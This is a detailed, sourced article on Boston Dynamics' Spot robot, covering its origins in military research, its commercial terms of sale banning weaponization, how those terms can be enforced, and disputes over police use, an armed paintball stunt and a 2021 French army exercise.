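# Boston Dynamics' terms of sale for the Spot robot and its position on military use

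## How Spot went from military research to commercial sale

Spot is a four-legged walking robot that Boston Dynamics, an engineering company in Waltham, Massachusetts, has leased to customers since 2019 and sold since 2020. It is about the size of a German Shepherd and carries cameras and other equipment up stairs and over rough ground where wheeled machines cannot go. Most of its users are manufacturers, utilities and other industrial firms. Every direct buyer accepts a standard contract, the Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale, which forbids using the robot as a weapon or to harm or intimidate people. In spring 2021, French officer cadets used an unarmed Spot to scout ahead of them during a combat exercise, and Boston Dynamics had to say whether its terms allowed this use.

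### What the robot can do

Spot weighs 33.8 kg with its battery, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications*. It is 1.1 m long, stands about 61 cm tall when walking and moves at up to 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. A battery lasts about 90 minutes, or about 60 if it also powers equipment on the robot's back. Five cameras around the body provide a 360-degree view, and depth cameras help the robot avoid obstacles within about two metres. An optional arm opens doors and picks up small objects.

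Extra sensors and cargo bolt onto rails along the back. The recommended maximum for this payload is 20.43 kg in the specifications but 14 kg on the company's product page, Boston Dynamics' *Spot*. The lower figure is probably out of date, because it also appears in press coverage of the 2019 launch, and the same page lists 1,500 robots with customers, while *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025) cites a company figure of roughly 2,000 in operation.

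An operator can drive Spot from a tablet while watching live video from its cameras. The robot controls its own balance and footing, so the operator only chooses where it goes. Spot can also walk a programmed route. Boston Dynamics (2023) describes a feature called Autowalk, which lets users record a mission once and replay it, including stops to collect data. That suits a plant where the robot makes the same inspection round every twelve hours. It presumably helps much less in a building that nobody on the operator's team has entered yet, and police operators still steer the robot and make the decisions themselves.

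### BigDog, the Marines and the first Spot

Marc Raibert founded Boston Dynamics in 1992 as an offshoot of the Leg Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The military then funded its research for decades, according to the Associated Press' *Dog-Like Robot 'Spot' From Boston Dynamics Now On Sale For $75,000* (2020). The best-known early result was BigDog, a petrol-driven walking machine for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm. BigDog was meant to work alongside soldiers on terrain that wheeled vehicles can't cross, according to Demaitre (2019) in *Spot strides onto the market, as Boston Dynamics’ Atlas gets acrobatic*.

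BigDog's successor was the Legged Squad Support System, or LS3, a robotic pack mule that DARPA first showed in 2012. It was to carry at least 400 pounds (about 180 kg) of supplies and follow Marines on foot. It could do the carrying, but its engine was far too noisy. A spokesman for the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab, Kyle Olson, called it "a loud robot that's going to give away their position", in words that Quartz reported in December 2015. (Some newspapers ran the same remark as a verdict on BigDog. The two names often get mixed up.)

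The company had meanwhile used some of its DARPA funds to build a smaller and quieter machine, the first robot named Spot. It weighed 160 pounds (about 73 kg), more than twice as much as the model now on sale, and moved its legs by hydraulics. In September 2015, staff from DARPA and Boston Dynamics taught Marines to operate it at their base in Quantico, Virginia. *Four-legged robot runs toward potential future with Marine infantry* (Keenan, 2015) describes a week of tests on hills, in woods and among buildings. The operator used a laptop and a video game controller to control the robot by radio from up to 500 metres away. In one urban combat drill, the robot entered a building before the Marines and peeked around corners to look for enemies.

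Ben Swilling, a roboticist at Boston Dynamics, told Keenan that Marines could use such a robot for "scouting or load carriage", and added that robots cannot get shot and cannot die. Less than six years before the French exercise, a company employee was publicly recommending such a robot for unarmed military reconnaissance. Nobody seems to have found this remarkable at the time, since the research was funded for that purpose.

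The Marines dropped both machines before the end of that year. Captain James Pineiro of the Warfighting Lab had praised Spot at Quantico as having "great potential for the future dismounted infantry", but according to Stars and Stripes, he later said it lacked the autonomy to serve as a "ground reconnaissance asset" because it was "controller-driven". Spot could also carry only about 40 pounds (18 kg), a tenth of the larger robot's load. Both went into storage, and the Marines planned no further experiments with them.

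These reasons were all practical. The Marines did not object to sending a robot in first, nor did Boston Dynamics object to supplying one. The gap has since narrowed but not closed. The commercial Spot carries roughly the same load as the 2015 prototype at less than half the weight, but a person still has to control it in an unfamiliar building.

### New owners and a commercial product

Google bought Boston Dynamics in 2013 and owned it during the Quantico trial. In 2017 Google's parent, Alphabet, sold the company to SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, and under SoftBank it promised to turn its research into products. According to Quartz (2019), Boston Dynamics hinted in May 2018 that a first model of Spot would be ready to lease by late 2019. This was a scaled-down electric design that the company had until then shown as SpotMini. Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean carmaker, agreed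 to buy Boston Dynamics in December 2020 and completed the purchase in June 2021. The French exercise took place between those two dates.

Boston Dynamics released Spot for commercial use on 24 September 2019. It did not publish a price, and interested firms filled out a form on its website. Under its Early Adopter Program, the company picked the customers and leased them the robots for short terms. Initial production was in the "early tens of robots" by the company's account, with a goal of 1,000 a year.

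At the launch, Boston Dynamics said that Spot, unlike its predecessors, was not intended for military missions. Demaitre reports this in a single sentence, with no further explanation. The statement describes Spot's intended use but leaves unclear whether the company would refuse to sell it to an army.

By June 2020 customers had leased more than 150 Spot robots. Customers used them to record progress on construction sites and to inspect power stations and decommissioned nuclear sites, and a few put them on stage or in theme parks. In Singapore a Spot walked through a public park playing recorded reminders for people to keep their distance during the coronavirus pandemic.

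### The Massachusetts State Police lease

The bomb squad of the Massachusetts State Police, the company's first police customer, had its robot before the public launch. It kept the Spot from 7 August to 5 November 2019, under an agreement detailed in Gizmodo's *U.S. Police Already Using ‘Spot’ Robot From Boston Dynamics*. The contact began through a member of the force's dog unit, who wrote to a lieutenant in September 2018 that a friend, then the safety officer at Boston Dynamics, had suggested showing Spot to the police to get feedback for development and for marketing to law enforcement.

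According to the records, the loan was meant to evaluate the robot for police work, above all for "remote inspection of potentially dangerous environments", as quoted in Nation Thailand's *Robotic dogs have been put to work* (2019). WBUR's *Mass. State Police Tested Out Boston Dynamics’ Spot The Robot Dog* (2019) revealed the main condition on use. Michael Perry, Boston Dynamics' vice president for business development, told the Boston radio station that the company's leases prohibited using the robot in a way that would "physically harm or intimidate people". He said the company leased Spot rather than selling it so that it could choose who got the robot and take it back if a customer broke the lease.

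The agreement also barred the police from taking or posting pictures of the robot, a condition unrelated to safety. Boston Dynamics itself had publicized the robot's police work in April 2019, when Raibert showed a conference audience video of Spot opening doors for the state police.

Besides testing Spot, the squad took it on two real calls, once to examine a suspicious briefcase and once to watch a barricaded suspect, according to Jarmanning (2019), in *Robotic Dog Aims To Help Police Take A Bite Out Of Crime*. Statt, in *Boston Dynamics’ Spot isn’t quite the terrifying robot hunter*, draws on 28 pages of police emails obtained by the magazine OneZero. According to the emails, the robot fell over "for no apparent reason" and had trouble with tall grass. When sent towards the briefcase, it went into its "sit" mode, but it eventually got there and sent back poor-quality video. The police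 called such faults "initial hiccups", and the company pointed out that this was early testing. In these accounts the robot only observes and films, much as in the Marines' drill, and none describes it touching anyone.

The public learned of the lease through the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts, a civil rights group. After noticing a Facebook post about a state police event on robotics, the group filed a records request on 7 August 2019, by coincidence the day the lease began. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Public records request related to the use of robotics* (2019) covered all records since January 2015 on the force's dealings with Boston Dynamics and three other robot makers. Its nine categories included contracts, policies on the use of robots, and any document "pertaining to the weaponization of any robotics". The group received no written response and seven files,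 none of which was a policy on robots. When WBUR asked the state police whether they had such a policy, they did not say.

Kade Crockford, who directed the group's technology programme, then asked for such a policy, for openness about the trial and for a state law on police robots. Crockford did not think the company's lease could replace a law, saying that "a terms of service agreement is just insufficient". The worry about weapons had a precedent. In 2016 police in Dallas fixed explosives to a bomb disposal robot, which like Spot was not designed to kill, and used it to kill a sniper who had shot five officers dead.

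The state police answered that they had never weaponized their robots and that Spot had served as a "mobile remote observation device". Boston Dynamics repeated that its agreement prohibited using the robot to harm or intimidate. In the BBC's *Call to probe Boston police tests of 'dog' robots*, a spokesman also said that the company was open to talking with rights groups and that existing laws on first responders' technology covered most of what its robots were doing.

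That last point has some merit. Thor Eells, who headed an association of tactical police officers, told WBUR that police who need a warrant to enter a house also need one to send in a robot. But a warrant governs entry, not what police may mount on the robot, and Massachusetts had no law on police robots that settled this. In practice, the clause in the lease was the only rule written for this machine. Crockford had the stronger argument, at least on openness, because outsiders learned of the clause only after the loan had ended.

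Despite the minor problems, the force bought its own Spot in 2020 and a second in 2022, each for about $250,000 with accessories, Kelly reports.

### Open sale, first in the United States and then in Europe

On 16 June 2020 Boston Dynamics (2020) opened online sales of Spot to businesses in the United States, at $74,500 per robot. Less than seven months earlier, Perry had said that one reason for leasing the robots was that the company could take them back. Selling them meant giving up ownership, so the company had to rely more on the contract to control how buyers used them. Perry acknowledged at the time that the company could do little to check a buyer's plans in advance, as Smithsonian magazine's *Businesses Can Now Buy Spot, Boston Dynamics’ Robotic ‘Dog’* reported.

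The press release covers the conditions in one sentence, which states that all orders are subject to terms of sale "which require the beneficial use of its robots". It does not define "beneficial use", and people interpreted the phrase differently. Seth Davis, who led field applications at the company, explained it as a ban on harming people "or simulating harming people". The Associated Press likewise reported that buyers must agree not to arm the robot or deliberately use it as a weapon. Gizmodo Australia interpreted it more broadly, as a requirement to use the robot for work that benefits humanity or that has traditionally put people in danger.

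The difference between the broad reading and Davis's explanation hardly matters for a civilian inspecting a boiler, but it does for a soldier. Scouting a building puts people in danger, so a robot that does it might well count as beneficial on the broad reading. Davis's explanation doesn't allow for that, and its second half could even apply to a military exercise, where all the harm is simulated.

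Sales in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada began on 9 September 2020, after Spot completed the CE marking process, which checks equipment against European product rules. Boston Dynamics' announcement, *Spot now available for purchase in the European Union* (2020), named customers who had already leased the robot. The architects Foster + Partners had used it to monitor building work at Battersea Power Station in London, the German company Merck KGaA had used it to inspect an exhaust treatment plant, and Kvaerner had used it to keep track of equipment at its Stord shipyard. The company again described Spot as "intended for commercial and industrial use" and repeated the sentence about beneficial use word for word. It also ruled out sales to countries under American arms-export restrictions, but did not mention the armed forces of the countries it could now sell to.

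Robert Playter, by then the chief executive, called the company's growing network of partner firms "a critical component" in supporting customers. The Spot that the cadets used the following spring came from one of those firms, the distributor Shark Robotics in France, rather than directly from Boston Dynamics.

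## What the terms of sale forbid and how they can be enforced

Buyers accept the terms of sale by placing an order or paying for one. The current version of Boston Dynamics' *Spot® Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) is 1.24, dated 11 December 2025. Its four pages mostly cover prices, shipping and repairs, and the ban on weapons first appears in the warranty section. Boston Dynamics rejects in advance any conflicting terms in a buyer's purchase order (clause 2.1), and only a written agreement between both sides can change the contract (15.6).

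This version now also appears at a web address that dates from May 2020, so press quotations are the best guide to what the first buyers agreed to. The core ban seems to have stayed the same. News reports quoted it in April 2021, and Boston Dynamics' *An ethical approach to mobile robots in our communities*, a post about the company's 2022 pledge against armed robots, gives nearly the same wording. The warning about homes has changed. In 2020 the terms described Spot as "not certified safe for in-home use", according to the Associated Press. The current text omits the remark about certification and allows exceptions where the robot's documentation provides for them. It is unclear whether the first buyers also had to follow the company's ethical principles, as buyers must now.

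### What counts as a prohibited use

Clause 5.2.2 forbids intentional use of the robot "to harm or intimidate any person or animal", use "as a weapon" and use "to enable any weapon". It also bans illegal or "ultra-hazardous" purposes, unstructured use in homes, and contamination that would keep the company from servicing the robot. Neighbouring clauses forbid abusing the robot, opening it up and modifying it without permission. Buyers who received an academic discount may use the robot only for academic work.

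The word "intentional" limits the ban to cases where the user meant the robot to hurt or frighten someone. The ban does not cover a Spot that startles a passer-by during an inspection or falls on someone's foot.

Boston Dynamics presumably doesn't apply its ban on "ultra-hazardous" uses literally. Clause 15.9 defines these as activities where use or malfunction "can reasonably be expected to result in severe injury ..." or extensive damage. Read literally, that could cover military uses that the weapons ban doesn't, such as soldiers relying on a robot to check that a building is empty, because a malfunction could get someone killed. But it would also cover bomb disposal, and the company's first police customer was a bomb squad. Although the contract forbids ultra-hazardous uses elsewhere, clause 15.9 also provides for buyers who go ahead with them, at their own risk and on condition that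 they cover any claims against the company.

### What a breach costs the buyer

A prohibited use voids the warranty, which lasts twelve months, or 90 days for parts that wear out, unless the buyer pays for a service plan. Free repairs are valuable because the robot is expensive and, as buyers must acknowledge, may occasionally fall over. But voiding the warranty has no effect on a buyer with a three-year-old Spot and no service plan, because the warranty has already expired.

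Under clause 8.2, buyers also promise not to use the robot in any prohibited way, so Boston Dynamics can sue them if they do. It would have to sue in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, without a jury. Proving a loss would be difficult. A video of an armed Spot might put off other customers, and the company could try to claim for that lost business. Neither side can normally claim for indirect damage of this kind (10.1), but clause 10.3 allows such claims for breaches of clause 8.2. The contract caps only what Boston Dynamics owes (10.2), not what the buyer owes.

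If the buyer's use of the robot injures someone who then sues Boston Dynamics, the buyer generally has to defend the company and pay (9.2). But the victim is not a party to the contract and probably could not enforce the ban.

Boston Dynamics' most powerful remedy is to disable the robot through its software. Buyers own the machine from delivery but only license the software that runs it. Under clause 11.1, this licence ends "automatically and immediately" if anyone intentionally uses the robot to harm or intimidate, as a weapon, or to enable a weapon, and the company may then disable some or all of the robot's functions. Illegal use, ultra-hazardous use, unstructured home use and non-academic use by an academic buyer have the same effect. Opening up the robot voids the warranty but does not end the licence. The company needs no court ruling and does not have to give notice, and the contract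 gives buyers no way to contest the decision short of going to court.

In practice, the process has been slower than this wording suggests. When open sales began, Perry said the company could decline to renew a licence, which would "eventually" deactivate the robot, according to the Daily Herald's *Dog-like robots now on sale for $75,000, with conditions*.

### Ethical principles and police policies

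Clause 8.4 requires buyers to follow the ethical principles on the company's website. In a statement on US Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Playter, as chief executive, described an ethical framework for the robots' use that is "implemented via provisions in our terms and conditions of sale".

The clause is a single sentence with a link to the company's principles. Boston Dynamics can edit the linked page at any time, but can change the contract only with the buyer's consent. A buyer could therefore argue that only the principles in force at the time of purchase apply, and the contract does not settle the point.

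The clause is also harder to enforce than the ban on weapons. A breach of the principles alone does not void the warranty or allow claims for indirect damages. It is also not among the misuses for which the contract expressly lets Boston Dynamics disable a robot, though the company could argue that the whole software licence depends on compliance with the contract. Otherwise, Boston Dynamics could sue for direct losses, which would often be close to nothing, or refuse to ship more robots.

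Police forces and other public safety bodies in the United States have extra duties under clause 8.5. Before the first robot arrives, they must adopt a policy on how they will use Spot and make its provisions public. The policy "should address issues such as privacy, surveillance, civil rights, and weaponization". They must also enrol in the company's basic training course. A separate paragraph requires public safety customers in any country to prepare a communications strategy and go through it with the company.

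The policy requirement answers part of what the ACLU of Massachusetts asked for in 2019. Boston Dynamics can enforce it by withholding delivery until the policy is public. But each police force writes its own rules, and the clause lists the topics they must cover without setting minimum standards. Armies and foreign police forces do not need such a policy.

### What the contract leaves out

No clause excludes military customers. The contract restricts how buyers use the robot but, apart from the usual export and sanctions rules, places few limits on who can buy it. Clause 13 suggests that the company expects government business. It confirms that Spot complies with the Trade Agreements Act of 1979, a US law that limits which countries' products federal agencies can buy. A Pentagon procurement officer might need that assurance, which is of little use to a factory owner.

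Buyers do not have to report what they use the robot for. They must warn the company in writing about possible contamination before it services a robot (8.3), but they have no similar duty to mention a weapon.

Boston Dynamics also cannot inspect a robot after selling it. Clause 12 lets the company use the robot's recorded data for repairs and product improvement, but a customer who keeps a robot offline presumably sends very little. Most checks therefore have to happen before the sale. In 2021 the company said that it checked purchases against the US government's list of denied persons and entities, according to Inquirer Technology's *Art installation showcases robo-dog paintball rampage; Boston Dynamics condemns use of tech* (2021). That check would catch a sanctioned arms dealer, but not an unlisted buyer who planned to misuse the robot. In the 2022 pledge, Boston Dynamics and five other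 robot makers promised to review customers' plans "when possible", according to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022). The terms of sale give the company no way to check later whether a customer kept to the plan.

The last gap concerns people who get a Spot from someone other than Boston Dynamics. The terms restrict resale by academic buyers, but no general clause requires a seller to pass the ban on to the next owner, who has no agreement with Boston Dynamics. The company keeps some indirect control because the software licence is not transferable. A second owner therefore has no right to run the robot and would probably need the company's cooperation to get updates.

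A distributor's customers are in a similar position. If the distributor bought the robot from Boston Dynamics, it accepted the terms of sale, while its customers signed whatever contract the distributor gave them. Boston Dynamics may well require distributors to include the same ban, but the requirement would have to be in a separate agreement, since it isn't in these terms.

### How a lease differs

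Customers can still lease the robot, which gives the company much more control. The table compares the terms of sale with Boston Dynamics' *Spot® Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025), which carry the same date.

| | Sale | Lease |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the robot | The buyer, from delivery | Boston Dynamics |
| Promise not to harm, intimidate or arm | Covers the buyer's own use | The customer must also ensure that nobody else breaks the ban |
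| Inspection by the company | No right | During business hours, on ten days' written notice |
| Passing the robot on | No general restriction | Only with the company's written consent |
| Ethical principles | The buyer must follow them | No such clause |
| Disabling the robot | Express right after listed misuses | No express right |
| Taking the robot back | No right after misuse | After a default by the customer |

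Under a lease, Boston Dynamics can act before any misuse happens, because "credible information" that a customer intends to break an important term already counts as a default (10.8). The company can then cancel the lease, demand all the remaining rent and repossess the robot "wherever found, with or without legal process". The drafting is untidy, because the remedies as a group require ten days' written notice, but the line on repossession allows the company to act without notice.

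The lease oddly has no clause on ethical principles, even though the company can hold lessees to them more easily than it can other customers. This may just be an oversight. US police forces have the same duties under the lease and the terms of sale.

### How far "intimidate" and "enable" reach

The contract does not define "intimidate", "weapon" or "enable", so the company's own decisions are the main clue to what it means by them.

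In June 2020 Perry told the Associated Press that the company had turned down somebody who wanted a Spot for a haunted house, because this "frames the robot in a negative context". The following February, in Digital Trends' *They strapped a paintball gun onto a Spot robot*, Perry said the company had turned down "a pretty lucrative sale" two or three months earlier to a haunted house that wanted the robot for a jump scare. Either two haunted houses had asked or Perry got the date wrong. This time Perry gave a different reason, that a jump scare "falls outside our terms of service".

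That is a very broad reading of "intimidate". Visitors to a haunted house pay to be frightened, and intimidation ordinarily means something closer to a threat. If a jump scare counts, a police robot at the door of a barricaded suspect would seem to count too, unless the test is the operator's purpose. The police could reply that they send the robot to look, and that any fear is a side effect. A company can also turn down a sale simply because it dislikes the idea, so the refusal is weak evidence of how a court would interpret the word.

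Davis's 2020 explanation is broader still, because it extended the ban to simulated harm. Read literally, it would rule out film shoots and paintball games as well as military exercises. The current contract contains nothing about simulation, and it supersedes all earlier communications between the parties, "whether oral or written" (15.5). A remark like Davis's would therefore not bind a buyer today, and a buyer could not rely on a salesperson's casual assurance that some use was fine.

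The word "enable" matters most for armed forces and the police. It clearly covers a robot that carries a gun or pulls its trigger, but less clearly one that finds a person whom somebody else then shoots. The narrower reading, in which the robot has to carry, aim or operate the weapon, fits Boston Dynamics' behaviour better. If providing video that made the shot possible also counted, an armed police team could hardly use Spot to locate a suspect, and the company openly sells the robot for such work.

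People inside Boston Dynamics have disagreed about what counts as a weapon. Semafor's *Worker backlash over flash bang grenades sank Boston Dynamics robot deal*, from May 2026, describes a planned sale to a police supplier that would have put stun grenades on Spot. According to a former employee, the internal ethics committee first approved the sale, which suggests its members did not think the standard ban covered a device that stuns people with light and noise. The company dropped the deal after staff protested, and said the deal risked "undermining our anti-weaponization pledge". A spokesperson added that the terms of that sale had barred use in protest control, so the company can add stricter conditions to individual sales.

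### The paintball stunt of February 2021

MSCHF, a Brooklyn art group that specializes in viral pranks, carried out the best-known test of enforcement. It bought a Spot, mounted a .68-calibre paintball gun on the robot's back and announced a livestream called "Spot's Rampage" for 24 February 2021. Random viewers would each get two minutes to steer the robot around a mock art gallery and fire the gun from their phones. The group argued that armies and police forces would end up using such robots as weapons, despite the cheerful videos of them dancing.

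Boston Dynamics had known about the plan for some time. By Perry's account, MSCHF first got in touch several months earlier, and Perry suggested that a Spot with an arm could paint live in a gallery. The group called this interesting, fell out of contact, and later came back with the gun. MSCHF's website claimed that Boston Dynamics "HATED this idea" and had offered two more robots for free if the group removed the gun.

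On the Friday before the paintball event, Boston Dynamics published a statement condemning any portrayal of its technology that "promotes violence, harm, or intimidation". It warned that breaching the terms of sale would void the warranty and "prevent the robot from being updated, serviced, repaired, or replaced", as quoted in *Boston Dynamics’ robot dog is being used for a ‘provocative’ paintball game* (2021).

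MSCHF's website told viewers that if the robot stopped working, they should know that every Spot had a "backdoor override". Matt Rayfield, a programmer in the group, had read the documentation and found it strange that Boston Dynamics could revoke access to a machine the group had bought outright. Perry told Digital Trends that the company could not "flip a switch" to deactivate a robot, but could revoke the licence of one whose serial number it had linked to illegal or harmful use. The robot would then lose its connection to the company's server for periodic updates and "won't be active anymore". Perry did not say how long that would take, but it was no threat to a livestream lasting a few hours.

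Perry also said that the company was evaluating its legal options, but that it was "unclear" whether the project broke the terms. That doubt is surprising, because buyers had to agree not to arm the robot. It may have been about whether a paintball gun is a weapon, or whether anyone suffers harm or intimidation when the targets are objects in an empty room. Perry's answer does not fit well with Davis's explanation from the year before, because a mock rampage with a paintball gun would have been an obvious breach if the ban had really covered simulated harm.

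The livestream went ahead. The Conversation's *Is Spot a good dog* says it ended with Spot "failing to function correctly", and Rayfield wrote in *Spot's Rampage*, on his own website, that the robot "didn't make it very long". Neither source gives a cause. There is no sign that Boston Dynamics disabled the robot, and a fall or an ordinary fault seems likelier given what Perry had said about the missing switch.

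VICE's *Boston Dynamics* took the company's statement as an admission that it has no control over a Spot after selling it, and welcomed that lack of control. It argued that manufacturers had used licences to take away buyers' control over their purchases, and that John Deere doesn't denounce farmers who shoot at beer cans from their tractors. The objection to such licences is reasonable, but the claim about control goes too far, since a Spot that can no longer get repairs or updates loses much of its value to a power station that wants to run it for years. Losing that support would have mattered less to MSCHF, which needed its robot for one afternoon. The haunted house had revealed its plans before the sale, so Perry could simply refuse to sell it a robot.

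## The 2021 exercise at Saint-Cyr and the company's answer

On 30 and 31 March 2021, five weeks after the paintball livestream, French officer cadets used a Spot and several other robots in mock combat at Coëtquidan, a military camp in Brittany that houses the army's officer schools. The Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan academy's research centre ran the exercise. According to Patrascu's *Spot Robot Goes Fighting as French Army Deploys It During Exercise*, about 80 students from one of the camp's schools, the École militaire interarmes, took part. Several English-language reports instead name the École spéciale militaire de Saint-Cyr, a more famous school at the same camp.

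### Three scenarios, each played twice

Jean-Baptiste Cavalier, an officer at the school, said the aim was "measuring the added value of robots in combat action", according to Engadget's *Boston Dynamics' Spot robot tested in combat training with the French army* (2021). (Engadget calls Cavalier the school's commandant, but *commandant* is also a French army rank, equivalent to major.) Patrascu, drawing on the French defence blog Lignes de défense, says the aim was to assess the robots' reaction time, aggressiveness and vulnerabilities. The academy also wanted its students to start thinking about robots on the battlefield.

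Gizmodo's *The French Army Is Testing Spot the Robot on the Battlefield* (2021) quotes Gérard de Boisboissel, a research engineer at the centre, as saying that four students prepared the project. They tried the robots in three scenarios, in which the cadets attacked and captured a crossroads, defended a position by day and then at night, and fought in a built-up area. The cadets played each scenario first without robots and then with them. Freethink's *Robot dog helps military students "survive" combat training* gives the opposite order, but most other accounts put the runs without robots first.

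The French arms maker Nexter contributed three machines. One was the Optio-X20, a remote-controlled tracked vehicle with a 20 mm automatic cannon and a machine gun. Army Recognition describes it as an armed version of a vehicle by the Estonian company Milrem. The other two were the Ultro, a robotic mule that carries up to 600 kg, and the Nerva, a small observation robot. Shark Robotics brought its own Barakuda, a wheeled machine with an armoured shield that soldiers can advance behind.

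Spot was used for reconnaissance. A post by the academy on 6 April opens with what looks like a radio message, "Je déploie le robot pour reconnaitre OSCAR3" ("I am deploying the robot to reconnoitre OSCAR3"). OSCAR3 is presumably a code name for a building or a point on the map. Participants told the regional newspaper Ouest-France that Spot could be a real asset for such missions because it sends images to soldiers who stay behind (Douïeb, 2021, *Boston Dynamics : l'armée française teste le robot-chien SPOT*).

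### What the cadets reported

Most of the press coverage repeated one soldier's remark to Ouest-France. "During the urban combat phase where we weren't using robots, I died," the soldier said, according to the translation in The Verge's *The French army is testing Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot in combat*. The soldier survived when a robot scouted first.

The cadets also complained that the robots slowed them down and that Spot ran out of power in the middle of an assault. Tangermann's *Boston Dynamics Robot Runs Out of Battery During Military Combat Drill* describes a newspaper photo of soldiers carrying the inert machine. Spot was supposed to protect them by scouting, but without power it was a heavy load. Under real fire they would presumably have left it behind.

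These are impressions from one exercise, and none of the press accounts gives casualty counts or times for the runs with and without robots. The cadets already knew the scenario by the second run, which favoured the robots. Because several robots joined at once, nobody could tell how much of any improvement came from Spot rather than the shield or the cannon. The soldier who "died" spoke only of "the robot". Engadget takes this to mean Spot, which is probably right, but he could have meant the Nerva, which is also a scouting robot.

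The finding that robots slow an attack is easier to believe, partly because the firms that supplied them had no reason to advertise it. It also matches de Boisboissel's later account of such exercises in general. *Le comportement du fantassin dans le combat robotisé* reports that soldiers keep turning round to check that the machine is following, and that the unit waits for it to get into position before starting each new phase. The paper recommends that operators stay slightly behind the fighting, since a soldier under fire cannot steer a robot. De Boisboissel adds that a study of how people behave under fire with and without robots would be a great help, which suggests that the 2021 exercise was not such a study.

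### How Spot got there and how the news spread

Accounts differ on how the distributor, Shark Robotics, supplied the robot. According to Freethink, Shark Robotics "sold" a Spot to the school, while Overt Defense's *French Army Tests Robots in Combat Scenarios* reports that the army leased it through a middleman. Engadget, citing a tweet by the academy, reports that Shark Robotics and Nexter lent the robots. A loan is most likely, since the academy presumably knew whether it had bought a robot. Nexter probably lent only its own machines.

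If the robot was on loan, the academy had probably never accepted the terms of sale. But Michael Perry of Boston Dynamics told The Verge that the company had clear policies forbidding both suppliers and customers from weaponizing the robot, so the ban seems to have applied to distributors too. It is unclear whether Shark Robotics had to tell the company when it supplied an army.

Lignes de défense, which Ouest-France hosts, covered the exercise on 31 March, while it was still going on. The academy then shared photos of a bright yellow Spot among soldiers in camouflage. L'Indipendente's *Anche l'esercito francese sta sperimentando l'uso di mezzi e cani robot* (2021) called the exercise a perfect advertisement for robotic warfare and noted that the public paid far more attention to Spot than to the machines built for combat. The story reached the American press a week after the first French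 coverage, when The Verge published its report on 7 April with the first comments from Boston Dynamics. Most later reports, including French ones, took the company's position from The Verge's report.

### Perry's answer

Perry began by telling The Verge, "We're learning about it as you are," and said the scope of the exercise was unclear to the company. Some readers concluded that Boston Dynamics had not known the French army was using Spot.

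The Verge corrected this on 8 April. According to its updated report, the company knew the French military was using its robots but did not know about this two-day exercise. A company spokesperson contacted Tangermann with the same clarification, and Engadget amended its article on 9 April. Tangermann's article still concludes that Boston Dynamics had "already lost track" of how customers deployed its robots, which is fair as far as this exercise goes.

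The correction made Boston Dynamics look more responsible for the exercise, which could otherwise have passed for a distributor's mistake. It meant that the company had known an army was trying out Spot and had apparently let the trials go on. This is hard to reconcile with the company's statement at the 2019 launch that Spot was not intended for military missions. It fits better with founder Marc Raibert's remark the same year that the company "will probably have military customers", which The Conversation recalled after the exercise.

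On the ethics of the exercise, Perry said, "We unequivocally do not want any customer using the robot to harm people," but called using robots to take soldiers out of harm's way "a perfectly valid use of the technology". The company was "still evaluating" whether to ban military customers from using Spot without weapons. It also needed to better understand the practice of sending the robot ahead of troops, "to determine whether or not it's actively being used to harm people".

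If the company had thought that its terms already ruled out scouting for soldiers, it would not have needed to evaluate a ban. But Perry did not say that the terms allowed such scouting. Perry's test was also narrower than the contract's, because the published remarks do not mention enabling a weapon.

The company is also unlikely to have needed time to understand the idea of scouting with a robot, since its own staff had taught Marines to do it at Quantico in 2015. It probably had not decided whether it wanted to be associated with that use. The timing was awkward because the New York police were facing protests over their own Spot in the same weeks.

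Douïeb leaves out this hesitation, quoting only the sentence about a valid use and presenting it as Perry's ruling. L'Indipendente also quotes the doubts and sees some inclination to tolerate military use, which seems about right.

Boston Dynamics had publicly condemned MSCHF's paintball project. When The Verge asked about the Saint-Cyr exercise, the company answered its questions but did not criticize the army or Shark Robotics in the published remarks. *Boston Dynamics robot used in French military training* (2021), a Boston.com article that recalls the earlier dispute, reports that the company did not return a request for comment on 9 April. MSCHF had mounted a paintball gun on its Spot and the cadets had not armed theirs, which alone could explain the company's different reactions.

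The trials may well have continued. Éduscol's *Robots chiens présentation de quelques modèles et applications pédagogiques*, a French teaching resource, mentions military experiments with Spot at Coëtquidan "since 2021". It lists observation, carrying loads and mine detection among the tasks that various armies have tried.

### Did scouting break the ban?

Nobody reported a weapon on the robot at Coëtquidan, and Douïeb noticed only a small action camera on its back. The cadets were not trying to hurt anyone, and their opponents were role-playing. On a plain reading of the terms, the two days involved no harm, no intimidation and no use of Spot as a weapon. The only remaining question is whether Spot enabled harm, intimidation or weapon use by someone else.

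Defenders of scouting can say that the exercise did not break the terms of sale, because a rifle works the same with or without a robot in the next room. A soldier who uses Spot to see what is behind a door is using it just as a police officer does when looking for an armed suspect. The need is also greater in war. De Boisboissel writes that infantry suffer most of their losses on reconnaissance, when they go looking for the enemy or run into a mine. If a machine can take over that work, banning it from doing so would lead to more deaths, a strange result for a rule against harm.

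The opposing argument is that scouting contributes to the harm that follows. The Verge called the distinction between scouting and harming "flimsy" when the scouting is the prelude to a military engagement. At Coëtquidan the two were not separate, because Spot was being used during an assault when its battery failed. De Boisboissel's paper, which is not about Spot in particular, describes how a robot can locate an enemy and pass the position in real time to a unit that destroys the target. It also cites two French officers who argued in 2013 that soldiers should destroy an enemy's robot without hesitation, because it takes part in the enemy's action.

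The presence of the Optio-X20, a robot armed with a cannon, makes this a practical concern. If Spot had found a target for the cannon, it would have enabled a weapon in the ordinary sense of the word. But the press accounts do not describe the two robots working together or the Optio firing. The Optio's presence shows only that the army was testing scouts and armed robots as parts of one force.

Critics can add that the combat was simulated only because the cadets were practising for real combat. They can also cite Davis's remark about simulated harm and the haunted-house jump scare that Perry ruled out in Digital Trends, and argue that rules against pretend frights should also cover pretend killing. Yet Perry did not raise this objection when The Verge asked about the cadets, which suggests that the company did not treat simulation as a breach in itself.

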